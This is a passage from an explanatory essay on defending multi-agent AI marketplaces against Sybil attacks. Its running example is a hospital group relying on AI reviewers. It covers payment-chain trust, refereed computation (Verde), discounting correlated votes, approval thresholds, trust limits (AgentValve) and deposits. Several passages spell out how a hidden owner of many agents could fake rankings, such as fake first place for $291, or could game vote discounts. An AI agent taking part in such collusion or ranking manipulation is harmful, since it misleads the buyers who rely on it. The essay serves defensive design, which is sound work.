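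A symmetric reputation function scores each identity only by its position in the network of ratings, so someone can defeat it by copying the network. Suppose reviewer one has the best reputation on the board and reviewer four has a poor one. Reviewer four's owner creates a false identity for every reviewer and has them rate one another just as the originals do. The function has to give the copy of reviewer one the same score as reviewer one, so reviewer four's owner now has an identity that ties for first place.

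An asymmetric function can start from the hospital group and measure trust outwards through parties the group has dealt with. The copied network has no such links to the group. This protection is incomplete, however. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) found mechanisms that still allow especially profitable attacks, and proposed stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's.

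In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built such a measure from payments between agents. Suppose the hospital group paid a translation agent $40, and another customer paid the same agent $10 and reviewer four $30. The smallest payment in this chain limits the trust it can carry, so reviewer four receives $10 worth. Reviewer four's owner could invent the other customer and fake the $30 by paying itself. But it would still have to pay the translation agent a real $10 for every $10 of trust, even if it split the payment among 1,000 invented customers.

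The researchers tested this on x402, a system agents use to pay for online services, using 66.1 million payments from March to August 2026. For 813 buyers that later tried a new provider, they checked how often each method had ranked that provider first. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to put a false provider at the top of all 813 lists.

| How providers are ranked | Buyer's next choice ranked first | Cost of faking first place for everyone |
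|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Number of customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 |
| Trust along payment chains | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The payment chains were about as accurate as the usual method in the middle row, and 23 times as expensive to cheat. Counting customers looks safest only because one provider had an enormous lead. Reaching the top ten on every list would cost $848. Even with payment chains, an attacker interested only in the biggest buyer could fake first place for $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer had spent.

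The test measured whether the rankings predicted buyers' choices, not whether the providers did good work. The protection also assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses. If reviewer four's owner also owned the translation agent, that owner could fake every payment in the chain except the hospital group's own, for little more than transaction fees. An attacker may need to do only one cheap job honestly to become a provider the buyer already uses.

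Much of the burden falls on newcomers. A buyer with no history sees no ratings, and a new provider has none until somebody connected to the buyer pays it. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a similar defence for social networks, which shuts out any account linked to trusted accounts only through one other account, and so also excludes real people with few contacts. Some unfairness may be unavoidable. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites a result by Friedman and Resnick that communities have to distrust newcomers when names are easy to replace, which wastes what the honest ones could contribute.

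### Running one member oneself

Some systems work as long as one member is honest, no matter who owns the others. The hospital group can guarantee an honest member by running one itself.

Suppose the relying party splits the patient-records key into five shares, all of which are needed to rebuild it, and keeps one. The other four holders then learn nothing about the key, even if one party owns them all. Separate ownership still matters for access, though, and any of the four can make the key unusable by deleting its share. The relying party therefore needs a backup, which it also has to guard.

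Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, apply the same idea to training and running AI models. A client gives one job to at least two providers. If their results differ, a referee with a modest computer settles the dispute:

1. Each provider sends hashes of its intermediate results, and the referee finds the first step at which they differ.
2. The providers send hashes for each operation within that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
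3. The referee recalculates that single operation and rejects any provider that got it wrong.

One honest provider is enough to get the right result, whereas a majority vote needs more than half of the providers to be honest. But a party that owns every provider can have them all submit the same wrong result, which leaves no dispute to settle.

The client pays for at least twice the computing. Honest providers' results also have to match to the last digit, and they often don't, because different processors add numbers in different orders and round them differently. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order, but it slowed a small Llama model by about 60%. Even so, the method takes less than ten times as much computation as the original task, while a cryptographic proof of the result would take at least 10,000 times as much.

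If the hospital group can afford to run a full provider, it already has the right answer and needs the other providers only as a backup. If it can't, it has to trust that at least one of them is honest, so it still needs to find out who owns them.

The method also requires a job with one correct result. It can show that a provider ran a reviewer's model properly on a given file, but not that the glove supplier is sound. For a judgement like that, the group could run its own reviewer and give it a veto. Owning the other nine reviewers would no longer be enough to get a bad supplier approved, though it would still be enough to get a good one rejected.

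### Choosing reviewers and merging suspects

On an open board, an attacker decides how many reviewers to enter. If the hospital group picks the panel, the attacker has to own the firms that the group happens to pick. The group could invite five established firms from different countries that use models from different vendors. The group would have to research who owns them itself, because no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct, as *Toward Web 4.0* points out.

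An invited panel excludes good reviewers that nobody has heard of yet. The group could reserve one of the five places for a newcomer, but the newcomer might be hostile. In the earlier example, a hostile party with one place out of five raised the error rate from 0.86% to 5.2%.

If the group suspects that one party controls several reviewers, it can count them as fewer votes. Bara shows that, in a simple statistical model, honest but correlated reports should count as the effective number of votes described in the discussion of shared models. Four reports with an error correlation of 0.5 would count as 1.6 votes.

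Bara also tested what happens without such a discount, in more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent. The agent wrote up to 32 reports on the same invented evidence, and a program combined them as if they were independent. The program's range of likely values contained the truth 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32. Allowing for the correlation between the agent's errors, which was 0.72, made the ranges reliable again.

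A hostile owner chooses what its reviewers report, so the group should give them at most one vote between them. Reducing each reviewer's weight isn't enough. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) calculates that giving five coordinated agents a weight of 0.31 each and ten honest agents 0.75 each reduces the coordinated agents' influence from 33% to 17%. But at the same weights, 25 coordinated agents would have 51%.

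Any discount can also reduce the voting weight of honest reviewers. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a network in which AI models rank one another's answers, and pairs lose voting weight if they put each other in the top half unusually often. Two honest models that regularly give the best answers would do this too. An attacker could also exploit the discount by imitating the wording and posting times of the strictest honest reviewers, to try to get the hospital group to merge them all into one vote.

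### Limiting what a hidden group can decide

The hospital group can assume that one party may hold up to three of the ten places, and require more approvals. It then doesn't have to decide which reviewers belong to the same party. In the table, honest reviewers are assumed to be independent and right 90% of the time.

| Approvals required | Ten honest reviewers turn down a good supplier | Three hostile reviewers get a bad supplier approved | Three hostile reviewers block a good supplier |
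|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2% | 2.6% | 15% |
| 7 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 52% |
| 8 | 7.0% | 0.02% | 100% |

Requiring seven approvals instead of six cuts the risk of a bad approval to about a tenth of what it was, but lets the three hostile reviewers block a good supplier about half the time. That may be a good trade if the group can easily find another supplier.

Another option is to put less at stake in each vote. With the gains and losses used earlier, the group could approve a full contract only if it put the probability of common control below 17%. If a small trial order would gain it 2 or lose it 3, it can accept a probability of up to 40%. Trial orders take time, though, and a patient owner may deliver good gloves until the big order arrives.

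*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) automates limits of this kind for payments between agents. An agent's trust in a provider is a sum of money, which grows by the amount of each payment to that provider that the agent reports as satisfactory. A payment goes through only if unused trust along one or more paths from payer to payee covers the full amount. The system then reserves that trust until the payer gives feedback or a deadline passes. If honest agents extend a total of 20 in trust to a group of false identities, they cannot have more than 20 at risk with that group at any time, even if the false identities extend 1,000 to one another. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit, whereas it grew in proportion to the number of identities under two rules based on public reputation scores.

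The system also blocks many honest payments. On a network of 1,055 agents built from Ethereum transactions in 2026, it admitted between 13% and 50% of requests, depending on the number and length of the paths it allowed. Another 44% could not have gone through at any setting, because the agents had extended too little trust to one another. On a much denser artificial network, the loosest settings admitted every request. A new provider has to buy its first link from a trusted member. The limit also covers only the money at risk at one time, so losses can add up over the years. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the system releases the trust and the same provider can cheat again.

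### Deposits and penalties

The group could also require reviewers to declare that they have separate owners, and penalise those that lie. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) proposes that agents in a voting group put down deposits that they lose for provably malicious approvals. Like the hardware tests, deposits don't create a Sybil cost by themselves. They deter a hidden owner only if that owner is likely enough to lose them.

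Suppose the glove supplier secretly owns six of the ten reviewers and stands to make $100,000, which it forfeits if someone exposes the fraud. If the chance of exposure is q and each reviewer deposits D, the fraud loses money on average when

q × 6D > (1 − q) × $100,000.

With a 10% chance of exposure, each deposit has to be more than $150,000. With a 50% chance, about $16,700 is enough, so better detection allows much smaller deposits. Few small firms can lock up $150,000 to review gloves, but the supplier might be able to, so a large deposit could drive away more honest reviewers than dishonest ones. Honest firms also risk false accusations. A 1% chance of wrongly losing $150,000 costs a reviewer $1,500 on average, which could be more than its fee.

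Each reviewer's owner could sign a written contract, which ties up no money in advance. The owner would name everyone who can direct the agent, agree to audits and accept a fixed penalty for undisclosed common control. This works only against firms that the hospital group can find and sue, and that can afford to pay, so it favours established companies over individuals and start-ups. The hospital group would also need an auditor, an arbitrator or a court to rule on whether two owners are really one, and would have to trust its judgement. A smart contract can't make that ruling, because it can confirm which key signed an approval but can't investigate who gives a company its orders.
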